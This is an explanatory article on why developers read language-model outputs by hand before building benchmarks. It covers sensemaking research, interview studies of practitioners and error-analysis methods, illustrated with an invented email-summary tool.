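# Reading model outputs before building a benchmark

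## What does it mean to read a model's outputs before building a benchmark?

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that replies to prompts from people or other programs. People who build products on LLMs need to know whether the replies are any good. They can read a batch of replies and note what is wrong, or they can write a scored test and run it every time the product changes. Many start by reading, in a notebook, a spreadsheet or a plain text file. Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight practitioners for *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, and all eight inspected outputs by hand.

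A scored test requires its designers to decide in advance what counts as a good reply. They can start reading outputs before they decide, and most of the disagreement about whether to read or test first comes from this difference.

### An invented example, and the terms it needs

In this invented example, a kitchen appliance company uses a tool built on a language model to summarise customer emails for its support staff. The summary appears above the email, and on busy days many staff act on the summary alone. Here are three emails and their summaries.

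| What the customer wrote | The tool's summary | What a reader notices |
|---|---|---|
| A blender arrived with a cracked jug. The customer has written twice already and wants a refund, not another blender. | "Customer received a blender with a cracked jug and would like a replacement." | The customer asked for the opposite. The two earlier emails are missing. |
| A long question about descaling a coffee machine with vinegar. Near the end, the customer mentions that the power cable gets hot and smells of burning. | "Customer asks how to descale a coffee machine and whether vinegar is safe." | Every word is accurate, and the fire risk is gone. |
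| A kettle is late. Will it come before Friday? | "Customer is asking about a late kettle. We have apologised and it will arrive by Friday." | Nobody has apologised, and nobody has promised a date. |

If the team had scored these summaries from 1 to 5 for relevance, meaning how closely a summary keeps to the subject of the email, all three would have scored well. But a support agent who trusted them would send a blender to someone who had refused one and descaling tips to someone with a dangerous cable. Scoring for factual accuracy would expose the problems in the blender and kettle summaries, but the coffee machine summary would probably still pass. Reading the summaries reveals more than these scores only if the reader also has the original emails, because all three summaries are fluent and show almost no sign of a problem on their own.

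Each summary is an *output*, which is what a model produces for one input. The *transcript*, or trace, is the full record of one run, including the prompt, the intermediate steps, any calls to other software and the final output. For the kettle email, the transcript might show that the tool searched old support tickets and retrieved another customer's ticket, which did contain an apology and a delivery date. A reader can see the false promise from the output alone but needs the transcript to see where it came from.

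A *construct* is the quality that evaluators want to measure, here perhaps usefulness to support staff. A *criterion* is a stated standard for judging whether an output is good, such as "the summary gives the action the customer wants". The *grader* is whatever assigns the score, which could be a support agent with a checklist or a few lines of code that reject any summary over 40 words. An *LLM judge* is a language model used as a grader. The team might give it the email, the summary and the criterion, and have it return a pass or a fail. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of inputs with a fixed scoring rule, which people run repeatedly to compare models or versions. This team's benchmark might be 200 old emails, with each summary scored on whether it gives the action the customer wants, run before every release.

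### Sensemaking and its costs

Researchers were studying this kind of reading long before language models existed. They called it *sensemaking*, which means working out what is going on in unfamiliar material by moving back and forth between examples and a provisional explanation. According to Matuschak's reading notes *Klein et al*, Karl Weick, the organisational theorist most closely associated with the term, described it in 1995 as a continuous alternation between particulars and explanations.

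Russell, Stefik and colleagues (1993), in *The Cost Structure of Sensemaking*, defined sensemaking more narrowly, as searching for a representation and encoding data in it to answer the questions that a task raises. A representation can be as simple as the column headings in a table. Their main case was a Xerox team that had to design one training course from the documentation of 21 laser printers. The team drew up a form for describing a printer, tried to fill it in, found facts that had no place on it, and changed the form. Russell and colleagues use the term *residue* for data that fit badly or not at all, and for parts of the form that stay empty. Residue leads people to add, split or merge categories. The printer form went through three major changes. One version did not clearly separate subsystems from components, so two people could reasonably describe the same printer in quite different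 ways, and the team had to fix that before it could compare printers.

They also wrote down what all this costs:

total cost = finding a representation + filling it in + finding the data + doing the task itself

In the printer project, a lead group spent two months on the form. Three groups then spent five months extracting and entering facts, and this work took over 75% of the whole project. Reading is slow, and most of the time goes into working through the material rather than developing ideas about it.

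Russell and colleagues point out that a ready-made representation removes the work of finding one and frees effort for other steps. This makes a borrowed benchmark appealing, because the email team could use someone else's test for summaries and have numbers by the afternoon. But a grader that scores from 1 to 5 gives every summary a number, so it leaves no residue to prompt anyone to change the scale, whereas a person filling in a form can see that the burning smell has no slot.

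Their comparison of manual and computer-based methods supports the opposite conclusion. In their model, the manual method yields more when little time is spent, and the computer-based method yields more beyond a certain point. By analogy, a team that will throw its prototype away next week should probably just read the outputs, while a team that expects to ship fifty versions has good reason to build a benchmark.

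### Where the explanation comes from

Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card, two of Russell's co-authors, later studied intelligence analysts and in 2005 described the analysts' work as two large loops. The foraging loop consists of searching for material, filtering it and "reading and extracting information", as quoted in *VTDP* (Visual Thinking Design Patterns). The analyst narrows raw sources to a "shoebox" of possibly useful items and then to a smaller evidence file. In the sensemaking loop, according to *Toward a Deeper Understanding of Data Analysis*, the analyst organises the evidence into a schema, builds a case, looks for support and re-evaluates the result. A hypothesis leads the analyst back to the evidence file, and sometimes to the raw sources.

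Klein, Moon and Hoffman (2006) argue in *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2* that people fit data into a *frame* and fit a frame around the data at the same time, rather than gathering evidence first and forming ideas later, as this picture can suggest. A frame is an explanatory structure, such as a story, a map or a plan, that determines what a person treats as data. In *Iceberg Sensemaking*, Berret and Munzner (2022) go further, criticising earlier models for positivist assumptions about knowledge and treating data as the visible tip of underlying schemas, some explicit and some tacit. The company's emails would be a fair example, because they arrive already sorted by a "reason for contact" menu that someone designed, and a reader who samples by menu category inherits that person's ideas.

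*FOCUS* (2007), a three-year project for the US Army by Sieck, Klein and colleagues, examines what people do with a frame once they have one. It distinguishes six activities: seeking a frame, elaborating it, questioning it, comparing it with others, preserving it and replacing it. Preserving a frame is the risky one, because it includes explaining away whatever doesn't fit. An initial frame also rests on little data, at most three or four pieces.

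Their experiments bear on who should read the outputs. In one, participants read about Serb students in Kosovo who had largely stopped taking a bus to college after the US Army withdrew its armoured escort. Half of the experts asked directly why the students had stopped riding, against 10% of laypeople and 4% of trained novices. Only three participants found the true reason, that the students' mothers would not let them go, yet participants grew slightly more confident after talking the problem through. The groups were small and the problem did not involve software. Still, it seems reasonable to guess that an experienced support agent would ask better questions about a strange summary than the engineer who built the tool, and that either of them could become overconfident after reading the outputs.

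### The loop at work on the emails

A developer on the invented team exports sixty emails with their summaries into a spreadsheet, which serves as the shoebox. The developer's starting frame is that bad summaries go off topic, so they add a column headed "off topic?". After twenty rows the column is almost empty, which makes it an example of unused residue.

The developer then notes "wrong request" beside the blender summary and gives the column a new heading, "inaccurate?", which also fits the kettle summary. The developer had believed that the tool never makes things up, so they check the transcript to see whether a colleague really did apologise, and find that none did. The coffee-machine summary is on topic and accurate, so it fits neither heading. It would fit "leaves something out", but so would every other summary.

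A support agent looks at the row and asks what staff would do after reading that summary. This changes the frame. A fault is now anything that would lead the agent to do the wrong thing, and the developer goes back over rows that had already passed. One had left out that a customer was writing for the third time. It looked like harmless trimming an hour ago and now looks like a fault. (Researchers call this movement in a reader's standards *criteria drift*.)

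By the end, the developer suspects that the tool loses whatever customers mention late in a long email. The developer then goes back to the raw mailbox and pulls out more long emails, including ones where the important part comes first.

### Data scientists and model behaviour

*What Did My AI Learn?*, by Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues, applies the idea of sensemaking to how data scientists work out what a machine learning model has learned. The researchers derived a framework for how people develop mental models of an AI system, meaning their working ideas of how it behaves. They showed how existing analysis tools fit the framework, then used it to design AIFinnity, a tool for analysing models that handle images and text. Ten data scientists thought aloud while using AIFinnity to choose an image-captioning model. Cabrera and colleagues found that the tool's workflow matched how the participants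 thought and helped them discover and validate a variety of model behaviours.

This is decent evidence that the theory describes what practitioners do, though the study had only ten participants, and the researchers gave them a tool designed around the theory, which makes a good fit less surprising. It is weaker evidence that practitioners do it well, because a think-aloud study of this kind doesn't establish that the participants chose a better captioning model than they would have by using a benchmark score.

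A related paper, *Zeno* (2023), calls the practical side of this *behavioural evaluation*, which means looking beyond aggregate figures such as accuracy to find patterns of output in particular slices of the input. For example, one slice might be long emails with a request near the end, and an average over the whole mailbox could completely hide a pattern there.

### Exploratory and confirmatory work

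The statistician John Tukey's distinction between exploratory and confirmatory data analysis best describes how reading outputs differs from benchmarking. In *Exploratory Data Analysis* (1977), he compared exploratory work to that of a detective, who follows whatever turns up, and confirmatory work to that of a judge and jury, who weigh a definite charge under rules that can't change partway through. Tukey thought that each needed the other, since a court has nothing to try until a detective has found something.

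Early reading is exploratory, so the developer above was right to change the column heading partway through and use one odd row to decide where to look next. With a benchmark, the team settles the inputs and the scoring rule before it sees the new results, so it can trust a comparison between Monday's version and Friday's. In *Sensemaking Interfaces for Human Evaluation of Language Model Outputs*, Gero, Kummerfeld and Glassman make much the same point about annotation and automatic benchmarks, which require evaluators "to know ahead of time what they are looking for".

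To demonstrate the alternative, they had a model generate 1,000 three-sentence stories about a toddler and a toy rabbit. They did not know what problems to expect, so they arranged the text in concordance tables, which line up every use of a word with the words around it. Within minutes they found a set of stories in which the rabbit's head came off. A standard filter for violent language might have caught some of those, but it would probably have missed their other finding, that many of the stories ended with the toddler in tears. They did not compare the tables with ordinary skimming, so it is unclear how much the tables helped.

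The outputs in which a reader first notices a pattern cannot also confirm it. Suppose a reader looks for twenty patterns, none of them real, and each has a one-in-twenty chance of looking striking in a given batch. If the patterns are independent, the chance that at least one looks striking is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The developer who suspects that the tool drops late requests therefore needs fresh emails to measure how often it does.

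Reading outputs can be confirmatory as well as exploratory, depending on whether anyone fixed the question before looking. Once the developer writes down a prediction and checks it against those fresh emails, the reading has become a small confirmatory test, even without a benchmark. Human graders who apply a fixed checklist to a fixed set of outputs are also doing confirmatory work, though they sometimes read very closely. Gero, Kummerfeld and Glassman used software throughout, but their work was exploratory. A benchmark can also become exploratory. If the email team reads every failure on its 200 emails, adjusts the prompt and runs the same 200 again, then after a few rounds those emails have become part of the exploration, and a rising score on them is poor evidence about next week's mail.

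## Why do developers start by reading outputs?

Developers whom researchers have interviewed mostly say they start by reading outputs because they have no right answers to compare them with, and because public benchmarks have little to do with their product. They seldom mention Tukey's argument that somebody has to find a question before anybody can test it, which would also be a good reason to read first.

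The fullest account comes from van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*. Between February and May 2025 they interviewed 19 people who work on products built on language models, including designers, software engineers, data scientists and two marketers. Their employers ranged from firms of fewer than five people to Fortune 500 companies, and their products included a speech system for hospitals, voice assistants for cars and a creative writing assistant. Most of the interviewees rent a general-purpose model from another company. They can change the prompt, the documents the system searches or the interface, but can't retrain the model.

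### Ten activities and two routes through them

From the interviews, the researchers identified ten kinds of evaluation work.

| Activity | Example | Participants (of 19) |
|---|---|---|
| Vibe checks | Trying prompts and judging the replies by feel | 12 |
| Collecting feedback from users | Thumbs up or down, or watching people think aloud | 17 |
| Working with experts | Lawyers checking legal accuracy | 15 |
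| Automated tests | Scores for overlapping wording, LLM judges | 13 |
| Working out what to judge | Turning "useful" into "saves money or improves quality" | 14 |
| Choosing metrics | Picking one number that managers can follow | 14 |
| Making improvised methods reusable | Building an internal test platform | 11 |
| Agreeing on what to evaluate | Meetings to find out what each person means by a term | 13 |
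| Documenting methods | Libraries of prompts, shared definitions of metrics | 6 |
| Arguing for evaluation | Making the case for time and money | 10 |

A vibe check is an informal trial in which someone prompts a model, reads the results and forms an impression. Twelve participants said they began this way, and one called such checks "irreplaceable". Seven did not describe starting with one, and more people mentioned user feedback or expert advice than vibe checks. But much of the work with users and experts also consists of reading outputs, which they do at the team's request.

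Only three participants could explain with any clarity what they did during a vibe check. One deliberately gave colleagues an imperfect prototype so they would see the errors and start thinking about what protection the product needed. Another kept a list of what he had liked or disliked in past outputs and turned it into criteria.

The designer of the creative writing assistant worked in what she called a "gigantic spreadsheet". She ran the same kind of prompt for different fictional characters and judged whether each reply would sound like a real person if she said it aloud, and whether it sounded like the character she could hear in her head. She scored each reply, she thinks out of ten, and compared the scores to see which prompt was doing best. She still described the result as "based on vibes". Her spreadsheet had repeated inputs, a scale and a comparison, which are most of the parts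 of a benchmark, but it lacked a criterion that anyone else could apply, because she scored the replies by how they sounded to her.

A data scientist who builds summarising tools for law enforcement first prompted a model by hand to get a sense of what to look for in the responses. He used that reading to decide what to collect, then wrote a set of prompts and ran them on several models with different settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. A program put all the responses into an Excel sheet, and he asked the tool's users to rate them.

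### Other evidence for the habit

Before designing an interface for viewing many outputs at once, Gero and colleagues interviewed eight practitioners, who varied widely in how many outputs they read. Some compared two or three. One start-up founder printed out a thousand, read them all, marked which ones "worked" and used those marks to choose a fine-tuned model (one given extra training for a particular use). Another founder put a few people in a conference room with a large pile of outputs. He particularly wanted to catch the rare bad ones, because they lost him his users' trust and an average score can easily hide them. Many of the practitioners kept their outputs in spreadsheets, which made the text easier to read and share.

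Developers were already reading outputs before the current models existed. Six months before ChatGPT appeared, *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* (Zhou, Daumé and colleagues, 2022) reported on 18 interviews and a survey of 61 people, about half of them in academia, who worked on programs that generate text. Among survey respondents, 77% always or often examined the generated text by hand. Of those, only 38% always or often followed a formal method. One interviewee described reading a lot of samples and choosing whichever system seemed better overall.

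However, 85% of the same respondents always or often used automatic metrics, so most did not rely on reading alone. Reading also didn't always come first. Among respondents who paid crowd workers to judge outputs, 47% said that a model always or often had to do well on automatic metrics before crowd workers saw its outputs. As one interviewee pointed out, metrics and human judges can give opposite results, so this order risks discarding a model that people would have preferred.

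For *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people at Microsoft and emailed a survey to 12,878 staff who might have worked on features using language models. They received 332 responses, 182 of them about such features. Of these respondents, 76.6% reported manual effort in evaluation, and 36.3% reported lacking proper evaluation mechanisms or having inconsistent ones. Van der Maden and colleagues misreport the first figure as the share of effort that teams spend on manual testing, and the second as the share of Microsoft's teams that have proper evaluation mechanisms.

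In a more recent study, *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed the teams behind 20 deployed agents, which are systems that use a language model and other software to carry out tasks in several steps. Fifteen of the teams had no benchmark set and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give different users different versions. In the accompanying survey, 74% of the 31 people who answered the question used human checking. Respondents could select several methods, and 52% used LLM judges, so the 74% figure does not establish the abstract's claim that these teams depend "primarily" on human checking. Human checking here also includes an engineer approving an agent's suggestion before it takes effect, which is a safeguard in daily use rather than a way to begin an evaluation.

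Outside product teams, *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers and found that 82% had tested models informally with their own prompts.

Nobody can tell from these studies what share of all developers read outputs first. The researchers found participants largely through professional networks, social media and referrals from other participants, and people who volunteer to discuss evaluation for an hour probably do more of it than most. Teams that gave up on evaluation are likely to be missing. Nahar and colleagues contacted far more people, but fewer than 3% responded, so their sample could easily have the same bias. The interviews also rely on people's own accounts. Someone who remembers moving steadily from prompting to a spreadsheet may have been less orderly at the time, and people may have thought of their reasons afterwards.

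A more serious gap is that none of these studies compares products from teams that read outputs first with products from teams that began with a scored test. The studies are good evidence that reading first is common, but not that it works better.

### Why reading comes first

Many products have no reference answers, meaning outputs that everyone accepts as correct and that a program could check new outputs against. An email, for example, can have many acceptable summaries, with no agreed rule for which ones are acceptable. One of the Microsoft interviewees said that the hardest thing had been deciding what a bug is, and that the team had argued about it many times.

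Builders of earlier machine learning systems trained their own models on labelled examples and could hold some back as a test. A team that rents a general-purpose model has no training data to hold back, so, as van der Maden and colleagues point out, it has to create test data from scratch.

Pan and colleagues describe an insurance agent whose developers learn of mistakes only through delayed consequences, such as financial losses or late approvals for patients. Coding agents are a rare exception in their study. A program can compile the code and run tests on it, so the teams that build these agents can improve them faster. This comparison suggests that whether developers read outputs depends more on the task than on their temperament, because they use an easy and trustworthy check when one exists.

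A public benchmark may have good answers to its questions and still not measure what a developer needs for a particular product. Some of van der Maden's participants used public leaderboards to narrow down their choice of model, but none reported evaluating a product with a broad suite such as MMLU, a large set of exam questions on many subjects. The paper describes participants as finding these benchmarks "bordering on useless", though the phrase came from one software engineer who works on process automation.

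All eight of Gero's interviewees said that automatic evaluations were no use for developing their applications. Several had checked whether models with higher benchmark scores worked better for them, and had found no correlation. The paper doesn't report how many models they compared or how they measured success, which weakens this evidence. A team that tries four or five models would struggle to detect even a fairly strong correlation.

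The examples are more persuasive than the counts. One participant in van der Maden's study filtered content for a media company, where a standard list of banned words doesn't work because song lyrics contain all of them and one musical artist is called Child Abuse. One team in Pan's study builds an agent whose tools and dialogue differ for every client, so no single benchmark fits them all. OpenAI concedes that for evaluations built around one organisation's workflow, "definitive processes have yet to emerge".

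Local needs are a reason not to borrow a benchmark, but they don't determine whether a team should build one. Five of Pan's 20 teams built their own: one wrote its test from scratch with answers from experts, and four assembled theirs from material they already had, such as logs and support tickets.

Developers start by reading outputs partly because it is quick. A developer can read twenty outputs in a morning, while two of Pan's teams spent months collecting and labelling data. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), teams can get "surprisingly far" at first with manual testing and intuition, and they easily undervalue formal evaluations because the effort comes immediately and the benefits build up later. The early advantage of manual testing fits the cost model of Russell and colleagues, in which manual methods yield more when people have little time to spend.

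Some of the best evidence on when people stop relying on reading comes from Arawjo, Swoopes and colleagues (2024), in *ChainForge*. ChainForge is a free visual tool that sends the same prompts to several models and shows the replies side by side. The researchers watched 21 people use it in a laboratory and interviewed eight who had already used it or its code in their own work. They distinguish three modes:

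- In *opportunistic exploration*, people send a few prompts, read the replies, and change the prompts or their ideas about the model.
- In *limited evaluation*, they have more outputs than they can comfortably read, so they write a rough automatic check and plot the results. The check is often crude. It might test whether a reply has the right format because testing whether it is true would be too hard.
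- In *iterative refinement*, the inputs and the scoring have mostly settled, and people make small changes to see whether the results improve.

About half of the laboratory participants, especially those with little experience, never moved past exploration. They had only 75 minutes, including a tutorial, so we can't infer much about what they would have done with a week. A more informative result is that the few who arrived with prompts or spreadsheets from their own work set up automatic checks immediately, because they had already done their exploring. The modes don't follow a strict order, and people sometimes scrapped an evaluation and went back to exploring.

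Developers also start by reading outputs because people may be unable to write down their standards, even for a handful of outputs. Arawjo and colleagues asked all 21 laboratory participants to choose the best of three models for making blunt emails sound professional. Everyone saw the same replies in the same order and had the same two written criteria: the reply should contain only the rewritten email, and the email should sound very professional. Eight people chose PaLM 2, seven chose GPT-4 and six chose Claude 2.

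The participants often noticed the same features and disagreed about their value. One praised PaLM 2 for its long emails, while another rejected it because they were too long. The researchers had designed the first criterion to count against Claude 2, which added explanations around its emails. Some participants chose Claude 2 anyway, in some cases because they thought users would find the explanations helpful. Each person was applying standards that the two criteria didn't capture.

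This supports reading outputs before writing a scoring rule, since a rule based on those two sentences would have missed much of what people cared about. If 21 people with identical instructions split almost evenly, a developer who reads alone learns little about which outputs other people would prefer. In van der Maden's study, a researcher who works on voice systems for cars described watching technical colleagues and a user react to the same behaviour. The colleagues saw a bug, while the user thought the system had done exactly what they wanted.

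Simple measurements sometimes corrected an impression people had formed by reading. Later in the ChainForge task, participants plotted the length of the replies to different prompts. One saw that his first prompt gave more consistent lengths than he had realised, and wanted to add some of its features to the prompt he preferred.

Organisational pressure leads some teams to take a quick look at the outputs and others to launch with no evaluation at all. A designer of vehicle voice systems told van der Maden and colleagues that an early project has to win support in an "internal ideas marketplace", so evaluation with users matters only as far as it helps the project advance.

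Once managers want to see results, though, they tend to want a number. One data scientist reported an F₁ score, which combines two kinds of error rate in a single figure, because her audience could follow one number without knowing what it meant. Academic researchers face similar pressure. In Zhou's survey, 77% of respondents said one goal of their evaluation was to report results in a paper, and Zhou and colleagues suspect this goal favours measures that reviewers already recognise.

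Privacy rules barred some of the Microsoft interviewees from reading business customers' prompts or the model's replies. They could read outputs from their own trial prompts and from invented test data, which may not resemble what customers really ask. About a quarter of respondents had started using LLM judges to assess real conversations that people weren't allowed to read.

### When a score leads nowhere

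Van der Maden and colleagues found another reason to distrust scores when they asked what happened after an evaluation. Seventeen of the 19 participants had trouble turning results into improvements, a problem the researchers call the *results-actionability gap*.

One participant's company makes case management software with a chatbot that answers questions from customers' documents. Her colleagues had agreed to measure groundedness, which means whether the retrieved documents support the answer, partly because it was the option people were "rejecting the least". When she asked what the team would do if the score were 0.5, the best answer she got was that they would monitor for trends. Nobody would say whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product.

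A score of 0.5 is hard to act on because several faults can produce it, and each needs a different repair. The chatbot searches a collection of documents, puts the passages it finds into a prompt along with the customer's question, and has the model write an answer. If half of the answers contain unsupported claims, the search may often return nothing useful, so the model answers without support from the documents. The search may also work well, but with a prompt that never instructs the model to stay within the passages. Or the prompt may include a clear instruction that the model ignores.

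A reader of the transcripts can often tell these cases apart, because the transcripts include the retrieved passages and the full prompt. In the invented kettle email from the previous section, the false promise matched a ticket that the tool had retrieved, so a groundedness check might well pass it. Someone reading the transcript would see that the ticket was another customer's.

But reading alone doesn't close the gap, and some of the clearest examples in the interviews involve comments rather than numbers. A small team had built a chatbot for training support and asked a range of people to try it. A young Black woman found it patronising, which had not occurred to the team. They accepted her judgement but didn't know whether to change the chatbot's tone, its persona, the length of its replies or the order of the conversation. Another participant described faults that arise from a combination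 of six components. With such faults, every step in a transcript can look fine.

Part of the gap also has little to do with diagnosis. The chatbot team could have decided in advance which score would make them withdraw the product, even without knowing what would cause a low score. Another participant described evaluators who report a problem late in development, and everyone agrees to launch and deal with it afterwards, a decision that a more informative test would not have changed.

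Van der Maden and colleagues recommend three remedies, drawn from related work and from participants who had made some progress. Teams can plan the evaluation alongside the product, writing down each component's most likely failure, how they would detect it and what they could adjust. They can keep a shared log of observations and decisions. They can also change one thing at a time and measure the effect, instead of rebuilding everything when the cause is unclear, which one participant admitted to doing.

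These are sensible suggestions, but nobody has tested whether they close the gap. The advice to change one thing at a time is also a poor fit for the participant's six components. If a fault disappears only when a team changes both the search settings and the prompt, testing each change separately will show no improvement. Scoring the search and the written answer separately would probably help more in that case, and would make the scores more useful.

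### A stage or a lasting practice?

Van der Maden and colleagues see reading and other interpretive methods as necessary adaptations to language models, and argue that these methods should be supported rather than replaced. They reject the view, which they attribute to Zhou's and Nahar's teams, that developers read because they lack good metrics and that better metrics should eventually make most of the reading unnecessary.

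The earlier papers hold the opposing view less firmly than this suggests. Van der Maden and colleagues quote the phrase "in-between phase" as Zhou's description of the field, but it came from a single interviewee, who was talking about people using every automatic metric they could find. Zhou and colleagues object to informal reading that researchers don't explain in print. They ask researchers to report how they read outputs and how the reading affected their decisions, which suggests they don't expect the practice to disappear.

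Metrics don't appear to be the main bottleneck in their survey either. When respondents ranked what limited their evaluations most, 59% put suitable datasets in their top three, 50% put expert annotators, and only 36% put relevant metrics.

Nahar and colleagues come closer to the stage view. They list manual testing as a challenge, calling it labour-intensive and inefficient, and count reduced manual work as a benefit of automated checks. Half of their respondents had already adopted LLM judges, but interviewees complained that the judges were "flaky", and teams often had people review the results. One interviewee thought full automation was impossible because the work "requires us to keep our brain on".

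Anthropic makes the clearest case for treating output reading as an early stage. It says that building without formal evaluations starts to fail once an agent is in use and growing, because users report that it feels worse after an update and the team can only guess whether they are right. The developers of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, began with quick changes based on feedback from staff and users. They later added tests for narrow qualities such as concision, and then for harder ones such as a tendency to over-engineer.

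Anthropic also argues that waiting to write tests can leave differences in interpretation unresolved. Two engineers can read the same specification and form different ideas of what the agent should do in an unusual case, and writing a test forces them to settle the difference early. This is a fair objection to a long period of unstructured reading, but Anthropic bases it only on its own work and its customers', with no comparison to teams that carried on without tests.

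Van der Maden and colleagues argue that reading outputs is a lasting practice, for four reasons. General-purpose models don't fit specific jobs neatly. Outputs vary from run to run, and people legitimately disagree about which ones are right. Familiar metrics produce numbers that don't make it obvious what to do next. New evaluation tools take more effort to learn than they seem to be worth.

Some of these conditions look more permanent than others. Tools can become easier to learn, and teams can design metrics that separate one component from another. Disagreement about quality is much harder to remove, because no metric can settle whether a customer or an engineer is right about a patronising tone. So the argument for reading outputs first is strongest for products like the writing assistant and weakest for coding agents, where tests already check much of the output.

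Interviews from four months of 2025 can't show whether manual testing will last. Van der Maden and colleagues note that Zhou's study, Nahar's and their own all found it, but those studies cover only a few years and three quite different groups. They acknowledge that their background in human-computer interaction inclines them to treat some difficulties as fundamental, and they suggest following teams over time to find out whether they are. Many of their participants were trying to move beyond informal testing. Eleven described attempts to turn improvised methods into reusable ones, and most said they had not yet succeeded.

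Most plausibly, developers start a project by reading outputs and return to reading them later. A new model or a new group of users can put a team with a mature benchmark back into ChainForge's exploratory mode. Pan and colleagues suggest that human checking may remain a deliberate part of how teams design agents. In their case studies, every team that used an LLM judge also used human reviewers. In two of the cases, the judge sends low-confidence answers to experts, who also read a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

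According to Anthropic, Descript, whose agent helps people edit video, made a similar change, moving from manual grading to LLM judges. It now regularly runs separate tests for quality and for regressions, which are things that used to work but no longer do. Its product team still defines the criteria, and people check the judges from time to time.

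## How do notes on outputs become a repeatable test?

Most of the developers in van der Maden's study who had tried to turn improvised checks into reusable ones hadn't yet managed it. The usual advice is *error analysis*, which means reading a sample of outputs or transcripts, noting what is wrong, grouping the notes into *failure types* and counting how often each type occurs. The team fixes what it easily can, then writes tests for the failure types that keep coming back and matter to users.

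Much of the current guidance comes from Hamel Husain, a machine learning engineer who advises companies, and Shreya Shankar, a computer scientist. In *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, Husain and Shankar (2025) call error analysis the most important activity in evaluation. They revised their instructions in September 2026, and they also sell a course on the subject. *AI Evals*, a longer set of answers on Husain's website, hamel.dev, says they have taught more than 5,000 people and offers readers a discount. It describes its contents as "sharp opinions about what works in most cases", and its numbers are rules of thumb from consulting and teaching.

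Husain (2025), in *A pragmatic guide to LLM evals for devs*, traces the method to grounded theory, which sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss set out in 1967 after studying how hospitals treat dying patients. Grounded theorists read interviews or field notes without a ready-made list of categories. They attach short labels to passages (*open coding*), then work out how the labels relate to each other (*axial coding*). They stop when new material no longer changes the categories, a point called *saturation*.

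Developers have kept these terms but simplified the method. In Strauss's later writing with Juliet Corbin, axial coding connects a category to its causes, setting and consequences. Husain and Shankar use the term to mean grouping similar notes. They also count the notes in each group, which matters more to a team deciding what to fix first than to a sociologist looking for an explanation.

### Choosing a sample and taking notes

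On hamel.dev, Husain and Shankar recommend a pool of about 100 varied transcripts, starting with a random sample. The number a team needs depends on how rare its faults are. Other ways of choosing transcripts find faults faster but miss some kinds. Choosing transcripts with complaints misses faults that users didn't report, and using a classifier to flag likely failures favours the kinds it can already detect. Husain and Shankar therefore keep some random transcripts in every batch.

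A team with no users yet can invent inputs. A team building a recipe app, for example, might list diets, cuisines and levels of difficulty, write twenty combinations by hand, then have a model produce more and turn each combination into a question. "Vegan, Italian, multi-step" becomes a request for a dairy-free lasagne that the cook can prepare a day ahead. Invented questions can expose a fault, but they can't show how often real users will encounter it.

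In open coding, someone reads each transcript and writes down whatever looks wrong. The process can be quick and untidy, as in *How to Master AI Evals*, the transcript of a video in which Husain and Shankar work through real conversations from Nurture Boss, whose assistant answers tenants' questions and books apartment viewings. In one conversation, a person planning a move from California to Texas accepts the assistant's offer of a virtual tour, and the assistant confirms the booking. Husain knows that this property has no virtual tours, so the assistant has actually booked an in-person visit. The customer then corrects the date, and the assistant makes a second booking without cancelling the first. Husain notes both problems and moves on. He estimates that each transcript takes about 30 seconds once the reader knows the product.

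At this stage, a note should describe what went wrong for the user without trying to explain the cause. This includes faults that have nothing to do with the model, such as a missing tracking link that the software can't fetch. In *Building eval systems that improve your AI product*, Husain and Shankar (2025) want each note to be clear enough for a new employee to understand and to come with a verdict of pass or fail. They prefer two verdicts to a scale from 1 to 5 because reviewers draw the line between a 3 and a 4 in different places.

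They would also give the final say to one person who knows the subject, a "benevolent dictator" such as a lawyer for a legal product. This greatly reduces argument but also hides disagreement, and the ChainForge study suggests there may be a lot of it. The resulting test will measure how well the product meets that expert's standard, which may differ from the customers'.

hamel.dev's *Evals* (2024) shows what a reader can catch that a standard score probably wouldn't. A developer of a text-message service for people who look after relatives had started tracking coherence, fluency and relevance. Husain's sample spreadsheet for the service has rows such as "Failed to recall previous discussion about respite care", with a note that the assistant made the same suggestion a week later. The repeated suggestion could be perfectly fluent, coherent and relevant.

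### Grouping and counting

A model can propose groups for the notes, but its first attempt is often too vague. In the video, Husain gives the leasing notes to Claude, which suggests headings such as "capability limitations". Shankar objects to a heading about "temporal issues" because she wouldn't know what to put under it if someone handed her the notes. "Date formatting error" would be better. She and Husain also recommend a "none of the above" option, since many notes that fit nowhere may mean that a failure type is missing. Russell and colleagues would call such notes residue. Husain and Shankar aim for fewer than ten failure types.

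Husain found about 40 faults in 100 leasing transcripts and counted them by type with a pivot table. Such a table is easy to misread in two ways.

Under Husain and Shankar's instructions, a person annotates at least 30 transcripts, and software then searches the rest for likely examples of the same failures. This is a sensible way to understand a failure type, but it fills the pool of transcripts with faults people already know about. To estimate how common each failure type is, a team should count only the transcripts it drew at random.

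The other problem is the denominator, because a low error count across all outputs can hide a feature that often fails. Suppose 5 of 100 email summaries give the wrong order number. If only 12 of the emails contained an order number, the tool gets it wrong in 42% of the cases where it could.

### What to do about each failure type

Suppose the developer on the invented email team reads 100 random summaries beside the original emails. The developer finds faults in 40 and notes only the first fault in each, as Husain and Shankar suggest for beginners.

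| Failure type | Count | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out something that would change what staff do | 14 | LLM judge | Deciding what matters requires understanding the email, and changes to the prompt haven't cured it |
| Gets the customer's request wrong | 8 | Fix | The prompt never asked for the customer's request |
| Reports an apology or promise that nobody made | 6 | Fix | The search retrieves other customers' tickets |
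| Gives the wrong order number | 5 | Code check | A program can compare the number with the one in the email |
| Runs over 40 words | 4 | Code check | A program can count words |
| Has clumsy wording | 3 | Leave | Staff still understand it |

Two of the six failure types are plain bugs. The team adds a line to the prompt, restricts the search to the customer's own tickets, and reads new summaries to check whether the faults are gone. According to hamel.dev, many teams find that their model ignores a preference they never stated, and it makes little sense to build a test for that preference before stating it. If wrong requests persist after the repair, the team can reconsider building a test.

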